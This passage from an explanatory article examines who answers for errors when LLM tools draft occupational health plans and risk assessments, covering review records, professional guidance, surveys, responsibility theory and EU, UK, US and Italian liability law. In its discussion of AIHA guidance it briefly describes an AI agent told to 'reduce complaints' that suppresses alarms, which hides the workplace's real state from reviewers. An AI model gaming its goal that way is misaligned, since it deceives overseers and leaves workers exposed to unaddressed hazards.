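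A signature is more informative if the signer states what they checked. For a surveillance plan, a physician might write: "I compared this plan with the hazard list of 4 May and the tests the law requires for drivers. I visited the depot on 12 April. I added drug testing. I did not check the noise measurements." The last sentence is as useful as the others, because the industrial hygienist can learn from it what still needs checking. Rusli (2026), in *Occupational Physicians Should Not Rely Solely on Artificial Intelligence in Fitness-for-Work Decisions*, warns against reducing the physician to "a human signature on an algorithmic conclusion". Requiring physicians to name the evidence they checked makes it harder for them to sign an AI's conclusion without reviewing it, unless they lie.

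Physicians can attest only to what they control, and a manager often decides how much time they have for each file and whether they can visit the site. That manager should sign a separate statement of the time and access provided. If the service allowed four minutes per file, the statement would record that figure under the manager's name.

### The record behind the signature

Rusli wants physicians to document how they used AI, what data informed the recommendation, which limitations they recognised, whether the worker could correct the information, what accommodations they considered and why they reached the final decision. Anyone reconstructing the decision will also need the tool's unedited output and the physician's own findings. The table shows an invented record for a surveillance plan covering the 32 heavy-vehicle drivers at the Italian site.

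| Item | Example entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Product, model version and date of use | Did a known fault affect this version? |
| Inputs and instructions | Risk assessment of 4 May, list of jobs, full prompt | Did the tool have the facts it needed? |
| Original output | Draft plan without drug testing | Did the tool or a person leave the test out? |
| Professional's own findings | "Pedestrians cross the yard where lorries reverse", noted before opening the draft | What did the signer know independently? |
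| Changes | Drug testing and tetanus immunity added | Did the review alter anything? |
| Reasons | An impaired driver endangers other people, and the law requires the test | Was each change justified? |
| Conditions of review | 40 minutes, one depot visit | Could the signer have caught the remaining errors? |
| Signature | Name, role, date and statement of what was checked | Who answers for the review? |

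Suppose a driver never has a drug test. The tool may have left it out of the draft, or the physician may have deleted it. Or the plan may have included the test and the clinic forgot to book it. If the test is missing from the final plan, an investigator who has only that plan can rule out the clinic's mistake, but can't tell whether the tool omitted the test or the physician deleted it. The investigator will probably start with the physician, whose name is on the plan.

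The health service has to keep its own copies of the tool's output and the documents it uploads. Running the tool again may not reproduce the output, because an LLM's answers vary and the provider may have retired the model. The vendor may also delete uploaded documents within days, as in the Italian study. The service may need to keep these copies for a very long time, because some occupational cancers appear decades after the exposure. US rules generally require employers to keep workers' medical records for the length of employment plus 30 years, and EU rules require records for workers exposed to carcinogens to be kept for at least 40 years after exposure ends. The AI records behind a surveillance plan should be kept for as long as the plan itself.

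The reasons for a fitness decision often include a diagnosis, so the full record belongs in the medical file. According to Rusli, the employer needs to know about functional capacity, restrictions and accommodations, but not unnecessary diagnostic detail. The service should use software that preserves earlier entries, so that nobody can rewrite the reasons after an accident.

At two minutes each, records for 1,000 drafts would take about 33 hours. Ordinary software can save the version, inputs and output automatically, so the professional only has to write the findings, changes and reasons.

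### A drivers' plan from purchase to incident report

For both heavy-vehicle drivers and warehouse workers, the Italian tool left out drug testing and danger to third parties. The two omissions may well be connected, since there is less reason to propose a drug test when the danger to others is left out. A 2007 agreement between the Italian state and its regions put driving heavy vehicles on a list of jobs that require drug tests because an impaired driver can kill other people.

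Before buying a drafting tool, the head of an occupational health service should run it on old plans for jobs with legally required tests, which would probably reveal this fault. The head should also name an owner for the tool, who must be able to switch it off. AIHA recommends a clear human owner for every AI agent, meaning a tool that carries out several steps on its own, and a drafting tool needs one too. For tools that count as medical devices, the checklist by Healey and colleagues calls for a clinical safety officer, who must be a qualified healthcare professional, and a hazard log, where the service could record problems such as the missing drug tests.

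When configuring the software, a physician and the vendor can build in the list of legally required tests. They should organise it by task rather than job title, because a rule for "drivers" would miss a warehouse worker who spends half the day on a forklift. Before the tool goes into use, the service should decide who will update the list when the law changes.

At the review, the safety professional confirms who drives what and whether people walk nearby. The physician then corrects the hazard list before reading the surveillance plan, because a plan without drug tests can look sensible when the hazard list omits danger to third parties.

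Each person then signs for their own part. The safety professional signs the hazard list, the physician signs the plan, and the employer signs a commitment to arrange the tests and release workers from their duties to attend them.

Suppose that the physician and vendor did organise the list by job title, and in September a nurse notices that the warehouse worker has never had a drug test. Nobody has been hurt, but the nurse files an incident report, and the tool's owner searches the records for every plan that involves a forklift. A physician orders the missing tests, and the owner corrects the list and tells the vendor. If the service only reminded the physician to be more careful, the other plans would still lack the test.

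Healey and colleagues tell services to document and report any AI-related incident and to use the reports to improve their processes. Services should also report errors that reviewers catch. A physician who adds missing drug testing to 30 drafts without reporting the fault protects those drivers, but a colleague who doesn't know about the fault may miss it in the next draft.

People report fewer errors when they expect to be punished for reporting them. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that protects pilots from some penalties when they report their own unintentional violations. An occupational health service could likewise promise not to discipline anyone for an honest error they report, while still acting against someone who signed plans without opening them.

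### What the professional guidance leaves undefined

In their guidance for the Society of Occupational Medicine and iOH, a British association of occupational health professionals, Healey and colleagues say that appropriately qualified staff should review all AI-generated content before anyone uses it. Clinicians should have the time and resources to oversee the tools effectively. Services should keep a register of AI use, and professionals should not rely on AI to make up for gaps in their own competence.

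The requirement for time is the most valuable part of the guidance, but Healey and colleagues do not say how much time is enough, who must provide it or what a clinician should do without it. If a service with few physicians requires them to review every draft, they may only skim each one. The guidance also names no outside body to receive incident reports, so other services may not learn of a fault that one service discovers. British services can report faulty medical devices, including software, to the regulator's Yellow Card scheme, but a tool that drafts risk assessments may not be a medical device.

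The guidance includes a risk checklist that rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A missing drug test that could, in rare cases, cause a death scores 3 (3 × 1). A formatting error that appears in every draft but harms nobody also scores 3 (1 × 3). A service should therefore look at severity separately before using the total to set priorities.

AIHA is stricter with individual practitioners. It holds them always accountable for the guidance they communicate and says "The AI did it" will never be an acceptable excuse. This discourages hygienists from passing on answers they haven't checked, but it makes no allowance for a hygienist whose employer refused a site visit. AIHA also recommends disclosing any use of AI to all stakeholders, even for translations and illustrations, but doesn't say how much detail to give. If every document carries the same notice, readers can't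 tell whether AI was used to select the hazards or only to illustrate the cover.

For AI agents, AIHA recommends logging every prompt and action, requiring a person's approval at set points, and holding periodic drills without the tool. It also warns that an agent told to "reduce complaints" might suppress alarms instead of dealing with their causes. A hygienist who reviews only the remaining alarms would think the workplace was improving. The person who chose the goal should be accountable for that failure, so the record of an agent's work should include who set its goals.

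*Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle* (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) presents the framework with the widest scope. It applies to any AI system used at work and covers seven stages: defining the system's purpose, acquiring data, training, testing, deployment, monitoring and retirement.

The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) lists actions for each stage of an AI system's life. When defining the purpose, an organisation should design the system with the workers it will affect. Testing should include high-risk prompts, to see whether the system gives unsafe answers. During monitoring, somebody should check ordinary incident reports to see whether an AI system contributed. At retirement, the organisation should document how the system worked and train people for whatever replaces it.

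These actions involve developers and managers long before a professional sees a draft, so the framework complements the other two documents well. But a small health service that subscribes to a finished product can't influence how the developer trained it. Bierbrier and Jetha also favour shared responsibility, for example through an AI committee. The institute's summary doesn't cover who decides when members disagree or who signs an individual output. Bierbrier acknowledges that organisations still need recommendations for specific systems. One named member should have the power to stop the tool, even when the committee shares the work of oversight.

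The 2014 edition of the International Commission on Occupational Health's code of ethics, which predates LLMs, requires full professional independence and forbids screening tests without sufficient predictive value for the demands of the job. The screening principle fits AI risk scores well. In the first section's invented example, only 14% of the workers flagged by the back-injury score would have been injured. A physician could reasonably object to moving people out of their jobs on that basis, though the principle sets no minimum percentage.

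The Board of Certified Safety Professionals, an American certification body, has long required its certificate holders to accept only work for which their education or experience qualifies them. Someone who knows lifting equipment thoroughly is clearly qualified to assess a crane, but the rule's general wording makes it harder to tell whether they are qualified to review an LLM's assessment of the crane if they don't know what LLMs tend to leave out.

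### Who reviews AI documents in practice

In September 2026, TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Of the 399 who could see how their organisation creates safety documents, 51% said it uses generative AI to help write them, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026).

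EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that only 18% of respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. The other 82% said there was no policy. Some of them may have had a policy they didn't know about, but that would be only slightly better for workers than having none.

Answers about independent review before use depended heavily on the respondent's role:

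| Role | Reported independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

TRADESAFE's vice president, Herbert Post, thinks leaders may assume that somebody checked a document when the people doing the work know that nobody did. This is plausible, but the respondents did not all work for the same companies, so the leaders may have come from better-run ones. Safety professionals may also have understood the question differently, since someone who checks the AI's drafts personally might not call that an independent review. A survey of this size probably included few safety professionals, so the 23% is a rough figure.

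Thirty-six percent of respondents had seen an AI-generated safety document with an error such as an outdated requirement or a missing step. One in five had seen an adverse outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss (11%), and 3% reported a serious injury. Workers judged the cause themselves, and several may have described the same event. TRADESAFE also has a commercial interest in concern about safety. A company could easily reduce the uncertainty by asking its leaders and its safety staff separately who checked the last five AI-drafted procedures.

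### The responsibility gap

Whether it is fair to hold the signer answerable depends largely on how much control they had. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias introduced the idea that nobody may have enough control. The paper starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have a choice of actions.

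With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the consequences if it behaves as the operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. No manual can describe everything a learning machine will do, because its behaviour changes with experience. Matthias concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict a particular action well enough to be justly held responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

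One of Matthias's examples is a system that detects lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the solution of having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He argues that the system is meant for places without experts, and that if every machine could have an expert to control it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

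That doesn't follow for occupational health, where a physician may use a tool to save time and can verify its output, though verification uses up some of the time saved. The United Kingdom is short of occupational physicians, so a service there could easily come close to the situation Matthias described, in which an expert is named on every form but hardly involved in any of the decisions.

Matthias also gives too little weight to foreseeable risk. He argues that statistics about a machine's performance don't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that it will be free of errors. But people are often held responsible for taking a known risk, even if they didn't know when the harm would come. A service that finds that its tool omits drug tests for some drivers can't predict which draft will be wrong next, but it knows that some will be. If it keeps using the tool without checking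 the drafts, it is responsible for the result. The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can unfairly bear the blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

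Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news reports focused on human error. A physician who approves a plan using only an incomplete set of PDFs is in a similar position to the operators.

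In the second case, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice at this, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The manufacturer knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

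American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish argues that automation has distributed control without distributing responsibility to match. The same could happen in Italy if physicians kept final medico-legal responsibility for fitness decisions while vendors and employers increasingly determined what information physicians saw and how long they had to review it.

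Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish expects operators to become "crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Her cases show that blame can be misplaced, but not how often this happens. They are a good reason to preserve the full record before anyone assigns blame.

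TRADESAFE's survey included a randomised experiment on blame. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. Some were told that a person had written it, others that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, and the rest that AI had drafted it without any review. When the procedure led to a serious injury, these shares blamed either company leadership or the safety department:

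| Origin of the procedure | Blamed leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 49% |
| Drafted by AI and reviewed | 39% |
| Drafted by AI without review | 56% |

If the three groups were about the same size, the 17-point difference between the reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts is too large to attribute to chance. The seven-point difference between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure could be due to chance. People apparently hold the organisation more responsible when it skips the review, which is reasonable.

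Only 9% of respondents blamed the employee who handled the unreviewed draft, while 28% blamed the safety department and 28% blamed the leadership. But safety professionals may have no power over whether their company reviews its AI drafts, and in the same survey they were the group least likely to report that it does.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard that avoids both a responsibility gap and a scapegoat. They developed it with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Like Matthias, they drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on responsibility and control, but they concluded that people can have meaningful control over a system without predicting or steering its every action. Such control requires two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

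Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Protecting others from an impaired driver is one such reason. A tool that tracks it will add a drug test to the plan when a warehouse worker starts driving a forklift, and remove the test if the worker moves to a desk job. A service can check this before buying the tool by changing one fact at a time in an old file and seeing whether the plan changes as it should. Based on the published results, the Italian tool would probably fail this check for drivers.

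Tracing means that the outcome can be linked to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and how it may affect others, and must recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible for it. They need not be the last person to handle the decision, so they could be a developer or a head of service.

In occupational health, the necessary understanding may be split between people. For example, an engineer at the vendor may know how the LLM fails, while only the physician knows the depot. The tracing condition is then not met, even though both are competent, unless the vendor tells the physician about the failures. The condition is also too easy to meet, because it concerns only understanding. A physician who knows a tool's faults but has four minutes to review each draft could arguably satisfy it. A fair standard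 must also require enough time and authority.

### The physician, the vendor and the employer

Rusli makes a strong case for keeping the physician accountable. A fitness decision can cost someone a livelihood, so someone must be able to explain it to the worker, the employer, a regulator or a court. If the physician can blame the AI, it becomes unclear who is responsible among the employer, the developer, the data provider, the health service, the insurer and the vendor. A worker who can't find anyone to explain the decision has no meaningful way to challenge it. The physician is also the person who can examine the worker, discuss the job and judge whether an adjustment would make it safe.

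The main objection is that AI may be more consistent and less biased than a tired physician. Rusli accepts that human judgement is imperfect and that no single method has been validated for judging fitness in every job, but sees this as a reason for physicians to use AI as an aid. This reply is sound where the physician has information that the tool lacks. Rusli also acknowledges that occupational physicians often work under time pressure, but does not discuss whether they should still answer for an error if their employer gave them too little time.

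In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation about AI in machinery, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that when technology creates new risks at work, those who design, manufacture and deploy it must be accountable, rather than workers. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a pedestrian. The driver brakes just in time, but nothing warned the driver of the fault, and no record shows whether it lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system.

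The best reason to agree is that these organisations can prevent the most harm. When a vendor corrects the missing drug tests, every customer gets the correction, whereas each physician can protect only the workers whose plans they review. A vendor that expects physicians to take the blame also has less reason to look for the fault.

But the forklift driver had only a second or two to react, whereas a physician may have an hour, a medical file and a telephone, and may know things that no vendor could. The people who "deploy" a tool can also include physicians themselves. A self-employed physician who subscribes to an LLM and uses it to draft fitness decisions has chosen the tool, set it up and reviewed its output, and can hardly shift the responsibility to someone higher up.

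Rusli's position is compatible with Ståhl and Romani's, because one person's blame does not reduce another's. A vendor can be fully to blame for hiding a known fault even if a physician is also fully to blame for not reading the plan.

If the physician had 40 minutes and the list of required tests but still approved the drivers' plan without drug testing, the physician should answer for that. If the service allowed four minutes and provided no list, most of the blame belongs to the manager who set those conditions. If the vendor knew that its product often left out the test and didn't disclose this, the vendor is to blame in either case. In every case, the physician still owes the driver and the employer an honest account of what happened, including how much time they had to review the plan.

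The physician also remains responsible for signing. A physician who had no time to check the plan may not be to blame for missing the drug test, but is still responsible for stating that they had checked it. They could have declined to sign, or signed only for the parts they had checked. Refusing is hard for a physician whose company may lose the contract, so the service should record each refusal and the reason for it, and send the record to someone other than the manager who set the deadline.

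## Who is legally liable when a worker is harmed

A worker who needs compensation has to find someone the law makes liable, and that may not be the person most to blame. Suppose the power line crew from the first section works for an Italian company, which subscribes in January 2027 to a new product that drafts risk assessments. The draft omits summer heat, and an outside safety professional signs it. In July, one of the crew collapses with heatstroke and suffers permanent kidney damage, which costs €600,000 in lost earnings and care.

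No court appears to have published a ruling in a case where an AI tool contributed to a faulty risk assessment or fitness decision, so lawyers have to reason from older rules about experts, equipment and products. Fisher Phillips' *Artificial Intelligence for the Safety Professional* (2025), a law firm's guide for American employers, lists the developer, the employer and the safety professional as potentially liable when AI overlooks a hazard, but cites no case in which a court decided between them.

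### Why the employer keeps its duties

The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), usually called the Framework Directive, requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". An employer without competent staff must bring in outside experts, but under Article 5 it remains responsible. If an employer remains responsible after hiring a qualified engineer, it must also remain responsible after buying software.

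The employer is also partly responsible in law for the conditions of the review. Under the Framework Directive, it must give employees who do safety work adequate time for it. If it uses outside experts, there must be enough of them, they must have the necessary means, and the employer must tell them about anything it suspects of affecting workers' health. If the safety professional in the invented case had ten minutes for the review and no chance to visit the site, the employer may well have broken the law before the crew started work.

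The directive leaves penalties and compensation to national law. In 2007, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case against the United Kingdom that the directive does not require countries to make employers pay regardless of fault. Countries may also excuse an employer for unusual and unforeseeable events beyond its control. Hot weather in July does not qualify as such an event, and several Italian regions have banned outdoor work in the early afternoon on the hottest days.

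In Italy, Legislative Decree 81/2008, the main statute on health and safety at work, lets employers delegate many tasks but not the risk assessment. The public insurer INAIL would compensate the worker regardless of fault, but it doesn't cover every loss. Broadly, the worker can sue the employer for the rest if the employer's breach amounts to a crime such as negligent injury, and INAIL can then reclaim what it paid.

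Under regulations from 1999, British employers must make a suitable and sufficient risk assessment and appoint one or more competent persons to help them meet their duties. The regulations define competence by training, experience, knowledge and other qualities. Subscribing to an LLM does not meet the requirement to appoint a competent person, though that person may use an LLM. Employers cannot use a mistake by the competent person they appointed as a defence in a prosecution.

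Since 2013, an injured worker in Britain has generally had to prove negligence, because a breach of safety regulations alone no longer supports a claim. A 1969 law makes employers liable for injuries caused by defective equipment, even when the manufacturer was at fault. That law mentions machinery, vehicles and clothing, so a worker making a claim over drafting software would have to persuade a court that the software is equipment.

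American employers have a "general duty" to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A regulator can show that a hazard is recognised by showing that the employer knew about it or that it is well known in the industry. Heat is a well-known hazard in power line repair, so the tool's failure to list it would be a poor defence. If the tool had listed heat and nobody had acted, its draft would be evidence that the employer knew.

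An employer that violates the general duty clause can be fined up to $16,550 for a serious violation (as of 2025), but the money does not go to the worker. Workers' compensation insurance pays the worker's medical costs and part of their lost wages without proof of fault. In exchange, the worker generally can't sue the employer and in most states can't sue a colleague either. A worker whose benefits fall short therefore has a strong reason to sue someone outside the company, such as an independent consultant or the vendor.

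### The professional's standard of care

An outside safety professional is liable in negligence if they owed the worker a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and caused the injury by doing so. The same standard applies when an LLM drafts the professional's work. A competent safety professional knows that people who climb pylons in July can overheat, so signing a hazard list that omits heat would probably be a breach.

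Causation may be harder to prove, because the omission may have made no difference if the manager would have scheduled the repair for mid-afternoon whatever the assessment contained. When the professional is an employee, the employer is usually liable for their negligence as well as its own. A worker who can sue will therefore normally sue the employer, which has more money and usually insurance.

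Professionals can also face criminal charges. After a fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers in 2007, Italian courts convicted the head of the plant's safety service along with senior managers. The safety head was convicted even though the role was advisory and others made the final decisions on safety spending.

Courts have had little chance to consider what happens when a professional and an AI tool disagree. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the question for American doctors. They combined three facts: whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it. In four of the eight combinations, the patient gets the right treatment and has no injury to sue over. The other four end in harm:

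| AI's recommendation | Was it right for the patient? | What the doctor did | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Rejected it | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Followed it | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Rejected it | No |
| Non-standard care | No | Followed it | Yes |

Doctors are liable in this analysis only if they depart from standard care and injury follows. The safest use of AI is then "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", according to the passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Price and colleagues noted a drawback: doctors have little legal reason to use AI to improve care. The third row is the troubling one for occupational health because exposed workers may have no claim if a tool correctly warns about an unusual combination of solvents and the hygienist ignores it, as colleagues would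 have done.

The analysis is an interpretation of the law as it stood in 2019. According to HealthExec, the researchers warned that the legal environment may change quickly.

### How people judge doctors who reject AI advice

Juries decide many American negligence cases, and they may not reason as Price and colleagues did. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020 with a representative sample of US adults. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer whose AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk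 of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added Germany. German judges usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, so the 248 German doctors in the sample represent the experts whose opinions would often decide a case there.

| AI's recommendation and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
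|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the doctors' second rating, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Both groups of American adults rated the doctor who gave the standard dose lower when the AI had recommended an unusual dose than when it had recommended the standard one, so they were not judging only whether the care was standard. Every group gave its lowest average rating to the doctor who overruled an AI that had recommended standard care, although among German adults some of the differences could be due to chance. The German doctors rated accepting the non-standard dose about as highly as accepting the standard one, which suggests that AI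 advice affects experts' judgments too.

The gap among Americans between accepting and rejecting standard advice was much smaller in the later study, falling from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two studies excluded participants on different grounds, so part of the fall may not be a real change of opinion. All these participants read a short text alone, without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors.

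### Mock jurors and a missed abnormality

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that is closer to the power line case, because it concerns something a professional failed to notice. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had read the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

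In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the account. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the account mentioned no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, only a third of participants sided with the patient if they also learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong. Bernstein thinks people may otherwise assume that AI is always right, and says those who learn about its errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. A service that records a tool's error rates can therefore use them in court as well as in deciding what to check.

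The order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI's result also affects how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up, published in March 2026, in which 282 people judged the same missed bleed. The AI had flagged the scan in both versions. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

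Writing down the main hazards before opening a draft therefore also has a legal advantage. But the second reading in the experiment did not help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. A service could gain much of the legal protection by requiring two quick readings instead of a careful one.

Suppose a tool recommends keeping an electrician off pylons after a fainting episode. The physician examines the electrician, finds a harmless cause and clears them to climb. If the electrician later falls, their lawyer will ask for the rejected advice before any other document. The researcher Grayson Baird says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the disagreement will count against them if they are wrong. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests, and in occupational health, workers would face unnecessary restrictions.

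### The Italian occupational physician

Italian law gives the occupational physician a part in the risk assessment as well as the fitness decision. Under Legislative Decree 81/2008, the physician collaborates with the employer on the assessment, plans and carries out health surveillance, and visits the workplace at least once a year, unless the risk assessment justifies a different interval. Failing to carry out these duties can lead to a criminal fine or a short term of arrest. In the invented case, a physician who worked on the assessment and never raised heat as a risk could therefore face questions alongside the safety professional.

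The decree also requires the employer to guarantee the physician's autonomy and provide the conditions needed for the work. A contract that allows four minutes per file is hard to reconcile with those duties, so a court would have reason to consider the employer's liability too.

Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on AI, has applied since October 2025. In health care, it allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to doctors. Since health surveillance is a form of prevention, this rule very probably covers an LLM that drafts fitness decisions. In intellectual professions such as medicine and engineering, the law also limits AI to supporting tasks and requires that human intellectual work prevail. Professionals must tell clients which AI systems they use.

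These rules establish who must decide, but they don't define what counts as deciding. The law sets no minimum time or level of examination for human work to "prevail", so a physician who approves a hundred drafts in an afternoon has formally made a hundred decisions. The law does delegate power to the government to write further rules on liability. Under that mandate, criminal liability should take account of how much control a person actually had over the AI system, which would help here. For civil claims, the government must consider rules on the burden of proof that protect the injured person.

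### Software as a product

Professionals often expect to be liable themselves. In focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted that final responsibility stays with them when they use AI. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear significant liability without a clear defect.

The law on defective products is about to become much less favourable to vendors in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, expressly includes software among products. Anyone whom a defective product injures can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

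The tool in the invented case went on sale in January 2027, so the new rules apply. A tool first sold in 2025 is still covered by the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. If the vendor replaced that tool's underlying LLM in 2027, the worker's lawyers could argue that the replacement created a new product, but the directive's articles don't specify whether it would.

A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and, if it is meant to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The last factor favours the worker, because a risk assessment tool is meant to prevent harm.

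The vendor's best reply is probably that the draft is only information. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. But the worker has the better argument, because a newspaper merely carries advice, whereas the tool's function is to generate hazard lists. No court has yet ruled on the question.

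The vendor might also point out that its instructions told users to have a professional check every draft, which is relevant to whether the product was defective. If the court finds a defect, however, the safety professional's negligence does not reduce what the vendor owes the worker, because the directive allows reductions only for the injured person's own fault, not for a third party's.

Several companies may count as manufacturers. The developer of the LLM can be liable if the LLM was a defective component, and the worker can claim the full amount from either the developer or the manufacturer of the product that contains the LLM. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the worker can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. A health service that builds a tool for its own use is also a manufacturer, so if it assembles a drafting system from a rented LLM, it may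 take on liabilities that it would have avoided by buying a finished product.

### Proving the defect

The worker still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Product Liability Directive makes this easier. Once the worker has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which here might include its test results for outdoor jobs and customers' complaints about missing hazards. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

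The court presumes that the tool was defective if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, if the tool did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the worker has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, such as heatstroke when a hazard list leaves out heat. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

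The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with emails showing that the manager knew about the heat and sent the crew out anyway. Unless national law excludes the defence, it can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That will be hard to prove when a test on a few dozen old assessments would have revealed the omission. The vendor also cannot blame a later update if it still controlled the software.

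The worker has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an illness was slow to appear. But a tool that leaves asbestos out of an assessment in 2027 could contribute to a cancer in the 2060s, when any claim under the directive would have expired.

### Countries that miss the deadline

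EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve countries, including Italy and Germany, had drafts. Italy's was a proposed legislative decree, *Atto del Governo n. 434* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

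A directive doesn't by itself impose obligations on private companies, so delay in turning it into national law matters. If a country has no new law in place when a worker sues, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it. The worker may then have to seek compensation from the state for its delay, a remedy the Court of Justice established in 1991 in a case brought by unpaid Italian workers.

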